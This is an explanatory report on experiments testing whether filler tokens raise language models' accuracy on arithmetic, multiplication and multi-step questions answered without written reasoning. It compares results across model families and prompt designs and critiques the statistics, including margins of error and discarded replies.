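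Accuracy had not clearly levelled off at 240 lines of filler, so the experimenter wrote up to 10,240 lines into the model's reply, filling about 40% of Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context window. Filler beyond about 10,000 tokens, or 5% of the window, brought no further benefit. At most, filler let the model handle about 0.8 more operations before its accuracy fell to 50%.

Gains should plateau once there is enough space for all the work that can happen in parallel. The remaining mistakes then have other causes, such as a misremembered fact. The decline at great length is harder to explain. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues saw a slight decline on two of their test sets and guessed that it occurred because such text is rare in training. The same explanation might apply here. The LessWrong experiments found no comparable decline in Opus 4.5, even at about 80,000 tokens.

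### Points and errors

Equal gains in percentage points can remove different shares of a model's errors. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on 1-fact addition and Kimi K2's accuracy on the equations by 18 points each. DeepSeek V3 had been getting 46% of its questions wrong, so its errors fell by about 39%, while Kimi K2 had been getting almost 82% wrong, so its errors fell by about 22%.

The share of errors removed is the gain divided by the baseline error rate, or

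gain / (100 − baseline).

Opus 4.5's gain on arithmetic removed about 21% of its errors (11.2 / 54.2). Its gain on multiplication was smaller in points but removed a larger share of the errors, about 35% (10.0 / 28.2).

| Model | Task | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 29.9 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1-fact addition | 18 | 39% |
| Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 10.0 | 35% |
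| DeepSeek V3 | 2-hop letter position | 9 | 23% |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.0 | 22% |
| Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 11.2 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-step questions | 16 | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 2-hop letter position | 6 | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 2-fact addition | 8.3 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2-fact addition | 3.0 | 4% |

In most of these tests, filler removed between a tenth and two fifths of the errors. "Removed" means the net change in errors, since filler also turns some right answers wrong.

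The table also shows that Gemini 3 Pro's errors on three-step questions fell by only a fifth, even though its accuracy nearly doubled. Opus 4.5's errors on multiplication fell by more than a third as its accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. The number of right answers is easy to double when the baseline is low.

When the baseline is high, a small gain can look large if it is measured as the share of errors removed. In Baherwani and colleagues' test, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four-digit multiplication rose from 98.5% to 100% with filler. That removed all of the errors, but there were only about 15 in 1,000 problems. Reporting the baseline and the gain together is best, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

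Both measures also depend on how hard the problems are. Filler helps Opus 4.5 little on problems with only one operation, and it won't help on problems with far more operations than the model can handle. The gain in percentage points should be largest in between, where the model gets about half the answers right. Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems are in that range, with a baseline of 45.8%. The same filler would probably produce a smaller gain on a test that also included many easier and harder problems.

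The LessWrong measure, which is how much harder a problem can get before the model fails half the time, avoids some of this. An improvement of 0.8 operations doesn't depend on how many easy or hard problems the test includes. But the measure only makes sense for tasks whose difficulty can be counted in steps, and one more multiplication may add more difficulty than one more addition.

### Compared with a better model

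Another way to judge a gain is to compare it with the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one. Baherwani and colleagues gave the same problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more expensive Opus 4.5. On arithmetic, filler raised Sonnet 4.5 from 31.5% to 40.2%, closing about 60% of the gap to the 45.8% that Opus 4.5 scored without filler. On multiplication, it raised Sonnet 4.5 from 61.0% to 65.8%, closing a little under half of the gap to Opus 4.5's 71.8%.

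In the LessWrong experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, could answer half the problems correctly without filler when they had about 3.8 operations. For Opus 4.5, the figure was about 5.2. Filler raised Opus 4.5's figure by at most a little over half of that 1.4-operation difference.

Such comparisons are rough. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking models by their figures, because they accessed the models through an outside service and could not control how each provider ran them. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the multiplication problems right through the service but only 90.6% when they ran it themselves, on the same problems and without filler. That difference of 8.7 points equals Sonnet 4.5's gain from filler on arithmetic. This problem affects the gains less, as long as the provider runs the model the same way with and without filler.

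### Compared with written reasoning

Written reasoning helps far more than filler. In the LessWrong experiments, Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched on got more than 99% of the arithmetic problems right at every level of difficulty, including problems with ten operations. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to half at about five operations.

Written reasoning raised the number of operations at which the model gets half the problems right from about 5.2 to more than ten, a gain of at least 4.8. Filler raised it by at most 0.8, no more than a sixth as much. The true ratio must be smaller still, because the model with written reasoning still gets 99% right at ten operations and would fall to half only well beyond that.

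The two sets of arithmetic problems are similar enough for a rough comparison in percentage points as well. If Opus 4.5 also solved about 99% of Baherwani and colleagues' problems with written reasoning, it would gain about 53 points over its baseline. Filler tokens raised its score by 11.2 points, about a fifth as much.

Filler does not save tokens compared with written working. The example (((38 − 71) × 4) + (95 mod 12)) − (−56) needs five short lines of working, such as 38 − 71 = −33. Those lines would take far fewer tokens than the roughly 200 in a count to 100. Any saving would have to come from faster processing.

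## Do all model families gain?

Not all model families gain from filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models from eight developers on the arithmetic and multiplication problems on which Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 and 10.0 points, again with a count from 1 to 100 as filler. All three Claude models improved on both tasks. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and two of Alibaba's Qwen models did not clearly improve on either. The other six improved on one task.

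| Model | Arithmetic | Gain | Margin | Multiplication | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | **+30.0** | 7.8 | 65.7% → 72.8% | **+7.1** | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | **+11.2** | 4.5 | 71.8% → 81.8% | **+10.0** | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | **+8.7** | 4.4 | 61.0% → 65.8% | **+4.8** | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | **+10.7** | 4.7 | 96.0% → 97.0% | +1.0 | 1.7 |
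| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | +0.1 | 0.3 | 98.5% → 100.0% | **+1.5** | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% → 26.2% | +3.0 | 4.6 | 33.2% → 30.9% | −2.3 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | −1.8 | 4.2 | 70.6% → 77.9% | **+7.3** | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | −0.6 | 4.0 | 92.0% → 95.1% | **+3.1** | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | +0.6 | 3.1 | 77.0% → 82.7% | **+5.7** | 3.5 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | +1.5 | 3.0 | 42.2% → 39.2% | −3.0 | 4.4 |
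| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | +0.2 | 2.8 | 31.5% → 35.8% | **+4.3** | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | −2.9 | 3.5 | 99.3% → 99.2% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | −1.3 | 2.7 | 69.6% → 69.2% | −0.4 | 1.4 |

Gains in bold exceed their margin. An asterisk marks a model whose interface does not let the experimenter write the start of the reply.

### Which changes are larger than chance?

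Each margin in the table is twice the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies, calculated for this report from the ± figures that Baherwani and colleagues give. If filler had no effect, a change would exceed its margin about one time in 20.

Baherwani and colleagues describe their ± figures as 95% confidence intervals, but for most models, as for Opus 4.5, they are too narrow. Sonnet 4.5's baseline on arithmetic is 31.5%, which on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.315 × 0.685 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. The paper prints ±1.5, where a 95% interval would be ±2.9. The printed figure with filler is ±1.6, so treating both figures as standard errors gives a margin of 2 × √(1.5² + 1.6²) = 4.4 points for the gain. If the ± figures were 95% intervals, the margins would be about half as wide, and at least five more changes would look significant, three of them losses.

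We would expect about one of the 26 comparisons to exceed its margin by luck, but twelve do, and all are gains. GLM-4.7's gain on multiplication exceeds its margin by only 0.1 points, so luck might still explain it. GLM-5, the later model, lost 3 points on the same problems, so the average change for the two GLM models is less than one point.

Both runs used the same 1,000 questions, so a paired test might confirm some of the smaller changes, including losses. Qwen3.5's 2.9-point loss on arithmetic is within the 3.5-point margin of error, but it would be significant in a paired test if the correlation between the model's results in the two runs was above about a third.

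### Too little room to gain

GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, so this task can't show whether filler helps it. Multiplication has the same limitation for Qwen3.5, which solved 99.3% of the problems without filler.

Gemini 3 Flash is a less extreme case. It started at 96.0% on multiplication, so it could gain at most 4 points. It gained 1.0, which removed a quarter of its errors. On arithmetic, its gain of 10.7 points removed 22%. Filler may therefore have helped Gemini about equally on both tasks, but with only about 40 multiplication errors at baseline, the multiplication gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Kimi K2.5 also had a high baseline on multiplication. Its gain of 3.1 points removed 39% of its errors, while Opus 4.5's gain of 10.0 points removed 35%.

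Baherwani and colleagues left a third task out of the comparison because most of the models had already mastered it. The task is to count the different variables that a short piece of code assigns values to. Qwen3-235B still made mistakes on it, and all 17 kinds of filler raised its accuracy. So it would be wrong to conclude from the table that this model can't benefit from filler, especially since some other kinds also helped it with multiplication.

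Filler tokens may not help a model with a very low baseline, because a little extra computation won't be enough if most of the problems it fails are far beyond it. Llama 4, the two GLM models and Qwen3-235B solved only 11% to 14% of the arithmetic problems, and some of the problems they solved may have needed little calculation. For instance, if the last step divides a positive number below 97 by 97 and drops the remainder, the answer is 0 whatever that number is.

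Baherwani and colleagues conclude that filler helps only once a model has some minimum ability at the task. Their clearest example is Qwen3.5. In the runs on their own hardware, it solved 0.9% of the arithmetic problems, and no kind of filler made a noticeable difference.

A low baseline doesn't always rule out a gain, though. With filler, Kimi K2 went from 18% to 36% on systems of equations, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. A baseline of 18% can mean that nearly all the problems are slightly too hard for the model, or that a fifth are easy and the rest are far too hard. Filler could help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

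No open-weight model gained on arithmetic, and a low baseline does not explain why. DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5%, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's 31.5%, but it lost 1.8 points while Sonnet 4.5 gained 8.7. The 10.5-point gap between those changes is more than three times its standard error, so the two models do seem to respond differently to the same filler on the same problems.

### How discarded replies inflate a gain

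Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, the largest gain in the table but the least reliable. The model often reasoned in writing despite the instruction to answer immediately, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, so the gain may partly reflect which replies were kept.

The standard errors (the ± figures) show how few replies remained, since n = p(1 − p) / SE², where n is the number of answers and p is the accuracy. For Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, 61.7% ± 2.4 without filler implies about 410 answers, and 91.7% ± 3.1 with filler implies about 80. The other 920 or so replies in the filler condition evidently contained reasoning. This fits the paper's separate finding that Opus 4.6 reasoned in about 90% of its replies when it had to write the count itself.

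Discarding replies that contain written reasoning can make filler appear to raise accuracy when it has no effect. Suppose that, without reasoning, a model gets all 400 easy questions in a test right and one in ten of the 600 hard ones. Its true no-CoT accuracy is 46%, with or without filler. But the model is more likely to reason in writing on hard questions, and asking for filler makes it do so more often overall. Discarding those replies therefore removes more hard questions from the filler results, which raises the measured accuracy.

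| Invented data | Easy questions kept | Hard questions kept | Right answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filler | 240 | 160 | 240 + 16 = 256 | 64% |
| With filler | 90 | 10 | 90 + 1 = 91 | 91% |

The measured gain is 27 points, although filler had no effect. Both accuracies are far above the true 46%, so the baseline is inflated too.

Opus 4.6's actual results could have arisen in much the same way. It answered about 250 arithmetic questions correctly without filler and about 73 with it. If most of the 80 questions left in the filler condition were among those 250, an accuracy of 92% would not be surprising. Its accuracy on all 1,000 questions could be anywhere from 25% to 84% without filler and from 7% to 99% with it, depending on how many of the discarded questions are counted as correct. The arithmetic test therefore can't show whether filler helps Opus 4.6, or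 by how much.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to reduce written reasoning by doubling the number of few-shot examples. Afterward, it appeared in only 0.2% of Opus 4.5's replies, but its share of Opus 4.6's replies fell only from 90% to 68%. Opus 4.6's accuracy on the remaining questions fell from 90.7% to 80.8%, as we would expect if they now included more of the harder ones.

Starting the reply with "Answer:" worked for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's interface no longer allows it for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's doesn't allow it for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. But discarded replies can't account for Opus 4.6's gain of 7.1 points on multiplication, because its ± figures correspond to about 1,000 answers both with and without filler. That gain is much better evidence that filler helps the model than the 30-point gain on arithmetic.

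GPT-5.2's 3-point gain on arithmetic may be overstated. The ± figures imply that nearly all of its replies were counted without filler, but only a little over half with it. If the missing questions were harder than average, the true change is smaller than 3 points and could be a loss. The number of replies counted for GPT-5.5 on multiplication can't be worked out, because a score of 100% has a standard error of zero for any number of replies. Its 1.5-point gain is significant only if few replies were missing.

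### One model through two providers

Qwen3.5's baseline on multiplication was 8.7 points higher when Baherwani and colleagues ran the model through OpenRouter, an outside service, than when they ran it on their own hardware. On arithmetic, the baseline was 18.9% through OpenRouter and 0.9% on their own hardware.

Both differences are larger than any open-weight model's gain in the table, so a provider that ran the model differently during the filler run could create or hide such a gain. There is no sign that this happened, and it would not easily produce twelve gains and no losses. But the possibility makes a single small change, such as GLM-4.7's, harder to trust.

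### Kimi K2.5 on two kinds of arithmetic

Whether a model gains from filler tokens can depend heavily on the task. Kimi K2.5's accuracy barely changed on Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems, from 23.4% to 22.8%, but rose from 31% to 46% on Brauer and colleagues' systems of equations. Brauer and colleagues used 1,000 questions per condition, which gives a margin of error of 4.3 points, so chance can't explain the 15-point gain. They report the best of several fillers for this model, but choosing the best is unlikely to add more than a few points.

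Baherwani and colleagues used ten solved examples and switched reasoning off through OpenRouter's settings. Brauer and colleagues used five examples and suppressed reasoning by writing an empty reasoning section into the start of the reply. These differences are probably not the main reason for the conflict, because Kimi K2.5 did gain on multiplication in Baherwani and colleagues' setup, with the same filler and nearly the same prompt. The conflict seems to depend on something about the nested arithmetic itself.

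The equations need fewer and simpler operations than the nested problems, which include division and remainders, but they also require the model to search the list for the right definitions. Filler might help with that search, as it may have for DeepSeek V3, but do little for a long series of difficult operations. Neither team tested this explanation on Kimi K2.5.

Selective discarding is also an unlikely explanation. In a separate test, Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler, and 29% of 1,300 replies did not follow the format. Most of those skipped the filler or had the wrong number of dots, and only 1% of all replies contained written reasoning. Among the replies that followed the format, accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler and 45.8% with a count to 25, close to the result with prefilled filler.

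DeepSeek's models show a similar contrast between the two tasks. V3 gained 30 points on the equations, while the later V3.2 gained nothing on nested arithmetic. Although these are different versions of the model, the null results in the table clearly don't show that open-weight models can't use filler for arithmetic.

The evidence for Qwen is weaker. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 480B gained only on the letter questions, by 4 points. If the model answered the same 637 letter questions as DeepSeek V3, the margin of error would be 5.6 points, so this gain alone could be due to chance. Brauer and colleagues call the increase small but consistent, and consistency is some evidence that the gain is real. They conclude that the effect is not universal even among mixture-of-experts models of comparable size.

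### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, gained more clearly than the two GPT models in the table. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports a quick filler test on nine sets of questions. The experimenter added a counting sequence of between 10 and 1,000 numbers to the user's message and told the model to give its final answer as the first token of its reply. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 replies, so the experimenter didn't need to discard any for reasoning.

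The table gives the gain in percentage points for four of the nine sets:

| Task | Questions | Baseline | 10 numbers | 100 numbers | 500 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 897 | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 188 | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash | 1,500 | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
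| Scheming, numerical answers | 106 | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

On competition mathematics, a filler of 500 numbers removed about 54% of the errors, compared with 43% for DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations. The 95% interval for this gain, which accounts for the shared questions, is 10.0 to 14.6 points. The gain grew with filler length and then levelled off, as it did in DeepSeek V3.

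The gains on Hash are smaller but also clear. The post lists Hash among the tasks that require serial reasoning, so filler seems to help a little even on these tasks. On three other sets, Astra's baseline was 99% or higher and filler made almost no difference. Gains were about half a point on a set about decoding hidden messages, and another set had only 36 questions, too few to support a conclusion.

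The drop in accuracy on the scheming questions is hard to explain. It was largest with only ten numbers and no longer statistically significant with 500. If filler only gave the model more room to compute, ten numbers should have had little effect. Perhaps a list of numbers just before a numerical answer disrupts the reply, but the post doesn't test this. The sample is also small: with 106 questions, each percentage point of accuracy is about one answer.

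Astra may also differ in design from the other models. Press reports describe it as a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through some layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cautions that the reporter may have misunderstood the technique. If the reports are right, Astra can do more serial work per token than its number of distinct layers suggests. But as long as the number of passes is fixed, filler still adds only parallel work.

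Astra can answer some questions that require chaining several facts together without filler. Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts, most of them of this kind. One asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra answered this correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. As models get better at answering such questions without filler, researchers need harder ones to test whether filler helps.

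No comparable filler test seems to be public for Claude models later than Opus 4.6 or Gemini models later than Gemini 3. Testing newer Claude models could be difficult because, Subramani suspects, it is hard to fully prevent Claude models from reasoning. This problem spoiled the arithmetic test with Opus 4.6.

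## Which details of the prompt decide whether filler helps?

A model that gains from filler with one prompt may gain nothing with another. To find out which details matter, Baherwani and colleagues changed the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 one detail at a time. Each prompt had ten solved examples, and the filler was the repeated word "pause".

| Filler | Multiplication | Gain | Arithmetic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
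| None | 71.8% | – | 45.8% | – |
| After the question | 80.7% | +8.9 | 52.5% | +6.7 |
| After the question, unannounced | 80.8% | +9.0 | 51.7% | +5.9 |
| Before the question | 73.4% | +1.6 | 44.2% | −1.6 |
| Written by the model itself | 82.0% | +10.2 | 53.5% | +7.7 |

The margin of error for a gain is about 4 points on multiplication and 4.5 points on arithmetic, calculated as in the comparison of model families.

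### Before or after the question

Filler before the question had no measurable effect on Opus 4.5, with one small gain and one small loss that cancel out. Moving the same filler to after the question raised accuracy by 7.3 points on multiplication and 8.3 on arithmetic. This fits both the theory and the null result that Brauer and colleagues got for filler before the question.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. Putting a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question raised the accuracy of six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. But these models were apparently free to write out their working, so the slashes may have improved the written solutions. The paper's explanation is that a little of each question word's attention goes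 to the slashes, which shifts the values inside the network's first layer so that fewer are close to zero. This explanation doesn't involve any work on the question at the slashes, and shifting the values directly, without slashes, also improved results.

The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. A gain of 2.6 points on MATH-500 is only 13 questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.8% without slashes in one of the paper's comparisons and 35.4% in another, a larger difference than any of the MATH-500 gains. Question marks instead of slashes lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.6% to 58.2%. Still, extra text could plausibly change a model's accuracy without giving it more room to compute. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that any such effect is at most a few points for that model.

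Filler can also hurt accuracy if it comes too late in the prompt. When Shi and colleagues put the slashes at the end of the input, accuracy fell to zero because the model went on writing slashes. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* describes a similar problem with filler between "Answer:" and the answer. After a long row of dots, the most likely next token is another dot. Both Baherwani and colleagues and Brauer and colleagues avoid this by putting "Answer:" after the filler.

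### Announcing the filler, and who writes it

Baherwani and colleagues normally tell the model about the filler in the system prompt. Removing this hint changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.1 points on multiplication and 0.8 on arithmetic, both well within what chance could produce. The model therefore doesn't need to be told about the filler to benefit from it. However, the prompt still included ten examples with filler before the answer, so the model had already seen the pattern before it reached the final question.

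Generated filler beat prefilled filler by only 1.3 points on multiplication and 1.0 on arithmetic, which is within the margin of error, although Baherwani and colleagues call it the most effective of these set-ups. In theory there should be almost no difference, because a transformer computes the same keys and values for the same text whether the experimenter or the model wrote it. A real advantage would have to come from differences in the text, such as a few extra repetitions of "pause", or from a selection effect. Selection probably played little part, because the reported margins of error imply that the paper counted nearly all of the replies.

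When Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler for Brauer and colleagues' systems of equations, 25 dots added 10.5 points and counting to 25 added 17.1. Counting takes up more tokens, which may explain why it helped more.

### What the filler consists of

The content of the filler matters somewhat for Opus 4.5, which it shouldn't if filler helped only by adding positions. Nearly all of the 17 kinds that Baherwani and colleagues tried gave some gain, and none lowered the model's accuracy. Strings of random tokens, such as "xQ7 bR2 mK9", helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication.

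A better test of whether the filler's content matters is to keep the same tokens and change only their order. Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. Scrambling therefore removed more than half of the 18-point gain from ordered filler, even though the number of token positions was the same.

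Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler can have any content as long as the sequence doesn't disrupt the model. They don't show how scrambled filler disrupts it. One possible explanation is that a transformer does some work at every position to predict the next token. This is trivial after "1 2 3 4", but after "17 4 22 9" the model may search for a pattern, which could interfere with its work on the question.

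The best filler also differs from one model to another. Counting worked best for Opus 4.5 but gave Qwen3-235B no gain with ten examples. Training can also change which filler works best. Before Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication by rewarding right answers, the NATO alphabet raised its score by 2.9 points and the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" raised it by 3.5. After training, they lowered it by 1.7 and 1.6 points, and counting and ellipses helped most.

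### Solved examples

With Qwen3-235B, the effect of filler also depends on how many solved examples come first. Baherwani and colleagues tested all 17 kinds on four-digit multiplication with three filler lengths. The ranges in this table cover those lengths:

| Solved examples | Kinds of filler that helped | Average change (points) | Spread between kinds (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 12 of 17 | −2.3 to +0.9 | 2.9 to 5.9 |
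| 2 | 16 to 17 | +1.6 to +3.0 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| 10 | 12 to 17 | +0.8 to +2.1 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| 20 | 9 to 17 | +0.1 to +1.4 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, some kinds of filler helped and others hurt considerably. With two examples, nearly every kind of filler helped a little. The average gain shrank as the number of examples rose to ten and then twenty.

Adding examples to the prompt also reversed the ranking of the fillers. Those that did the most harm without examples, such as random numbers and the digits of pi, were among the most helpful with five or ten. Counting did the opposite. In one set of runs, it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without examples but lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten.

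Baherwani and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that filler and the preceding text act together through attention. Part of it may also have a simpler reason. If a string of random digits follows "What is 4127 times 8356?" without explanation, the model could treat the digits as part of the problem. A few solved examples show that they are irrelevant. This would explain why digits do harm without examples, but not why they do better than other fillers when examples are given.

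The reversal is also small. With ten examples, the 17 kinds of filler differed by only about a point, and chance could account for much of that if the model answered each question once. The differences were large only without examples. Adding ten examples raised the model's accuracy from 57.3% to 70.3% in the runs above, a larger effect than any of these fillers had.

Some models gain from filler even without examples in the prompt. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, 64 spaces raised the accuracy of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 42.7% to 53.0% on the harder school science questions of ARC Challenge. Filler had little effect on larger models. At best, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 95.2% to 95.4% on the same questions and from 82.5% to 82.7% on the exam questions of MMLU. Very long filler greatly reduced accuracy. With 2,048 spaces, Qwen2.5-32B fell to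 45.9% on MMLU.

### When filler breaks the answer format

The largest effect of filler content in any of these tests is a loss. Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware with ten examples, and it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler. Filler changed that figure as follows:

| Filler | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
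| Digits of pi | +1.2 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| "pause" | −78.9 |
| US states | −89.7 |
| Animals, fruits or the NATO alphabet | −90.6 |

With a list of animals as filler, the model got none of the multiplication problems right because it wrote long texts instead of giving a number. Baherwani and colleagues also mixed animal names with Fibonacci numbers, and when at least a quarter of the filler was animals, the replies were so long that the server timed out. This happened even though all ten examples showed the same kind of filler followed by a short answer.

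The same problem may explain why Qwen3.5 scored 0.0% without examples, with or without filler. The model solved 90.6% of the problems after seeing ten examples, so it evidently can multiply and more likely failed to give its answer in the required form. Baherwani and colleagues instead cite the 0.0% score as a case in which filler can't help because the model can't do the task.

Accuracy in these tests therefore depends on both finding the right answer and giving it in the right form. A filler that made a model follow the format more often would raise accuracy without any extra computation. Experimenters can check for this by counting the replies that break the format. On multiple-choice questions, they can avoid the problem by comparing only the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters, as *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* does.

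### Repeating the prompt, and padding it with periods

Not every recent test finds a gain. In December 2025, the month of Greenblatt's first report, three researchers at Google published a null result. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, mainly wanted to know whether models answer better if they receive the whole prompt twice. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models:

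- Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Lite
- GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- DeepSeek V3

The 70 comparisons covered seven benchmarks, three of them in two versions. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1 by McNemar's test), but chance alone would produce only three or four such improvements.

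Repeating a prompt also makes it longer, so the extra positions alone might have helped. To check, Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with a string of periods of the same length. The periods did not improve performance.

The second copy of the prompt helps because of its content. If a prompt lists the answer options before the question, the vectors for the options can't reflect the question, which comes later. In a second copy, every word can draw on the entire first copy. Leviathan and colleagues found larger gains when the options came first, as this explanation predicts. The most striking gain came on a task they designed, in which the model is given a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite from 21% to 97%.

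Later work supports the idea that the content of the repeated text matters. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict from the text before them. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% on seven benchmarks without repetition, 68.5% with the full prompt repeated and 68.3% with only the selected tokens repeated. But full repetition lowered the same model's score on MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3%, and *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, reports that repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku.

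Repeating only the question seems to do little. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on questions about a passage and found no significant change from repeating each question three or five times. In the main set-up the passage came first, so a model could already use all of it when processing a single copy of the question.

### DeepSeek V3 on both sides

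DeepSeek V3 gained nothing from periods in Leviathan and colleagues' tests but up to 30 points from filler in Brauer and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Padding test (no gain) | Filler test (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Science and exam questions, mathematics, finding names in a list | Sums with recalled facts, letters of names, systems of equations |
| Solved examples | None | Five, each with filler |
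| What the prompt says about the filler | The periods are irrelevant and the model should ignore them | Filler will come before the answer |
| Length of filler | As long as the prompt | From a few dots to several hundred |

Length is probably not the reason, since every length of filler helped DeepSeek V3 with the equations.

The questions probably explain part of the difference. Three of Leviathan and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. On two of them, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA, even written reasoning added only two to three points in the 2023 tests. Qwen2.5-32B's flat results on ARC also fit this explanation. Shaier and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3 on HotPotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Its accuracy was 63% with one copy of the question and 62% with five, even though the extra copies gave it more positions after the first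 copy, much as filler would.

But the questions can't be the whole explanation. Leviathan and colleagues also used two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, on which models usually do much worse without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra later gained up to 12 points from filler on competition mathematics, so filler can help at least one model with problems of this kind.

The lack of examples may also matter. In Qwen3-235B, adding two examples to a prompt with none changed the average effect of filler from roughly zero or negative to positive. DeepSeek V3 might need a few examples too, but neither team varied the number of examples for this model.

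The strangest difference is the instruction to ignore the periods. If the model obeys by paying less attention to them, the position that produces the answer may not receive whatever information their vectors contain. It is unclear how much an instruction can reduce this attention. Removing a hint about filler made no difference to Opus 4.5, but that result doesn't show what an instruction to ignore the filler would do.

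The two teams may have tested different versions of DeepSeek V3. Brauer and colleagues used the version of 24 March 2025 when they ran the model on their own hardware. Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March, so they probably used an earlier version for at least some of them.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving DeepSeek V3 the systems of equations with the padding prompt, then adding the examples and removing the instruction, one change at a time. Until then, the null result shows that filler doesn't help with every prompt, but it doesn't contradict the gains.

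### Is filler only a cue?

If filler is only a cue, for example that the reply should be a bare number, it helps the model make better use of the computation it already had, rather than adding useful computation.

Ten solved multiplication problems raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 13 points, even though they contain no information about the product of two other numbers. A cue can therefore have an effect large enough to explain the gain of 9 or 10 points from filler. In the tests of Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, however, the baseline prompt already contained examples, so a further cue had less to add.

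The tests on Opus 4.5 rule out the simplest versions of the objection. The announcement in the system prompt was not the cue, since removing it did not reduce the gain. Filler before the question worked less well than filler after it, so not just any unusual text in the prompt is enough. A cue that works only just before the answer is still possible, because filler after the question is also closer to the answer.

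Brauer and colleagues argue that the examples can't be responsible for the gains either, because the number and layout of the examples are the same in every condition, while the gain varies with the kind of filler, its length and its position. The gradual rise in the gain as filler gets longer is probably still the best behavioural evidence against the idea that filler works as a cue. The lower accuracy with scrambled filler is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that disorder interferes with a computation or that scrambled numbers are a worse cue.

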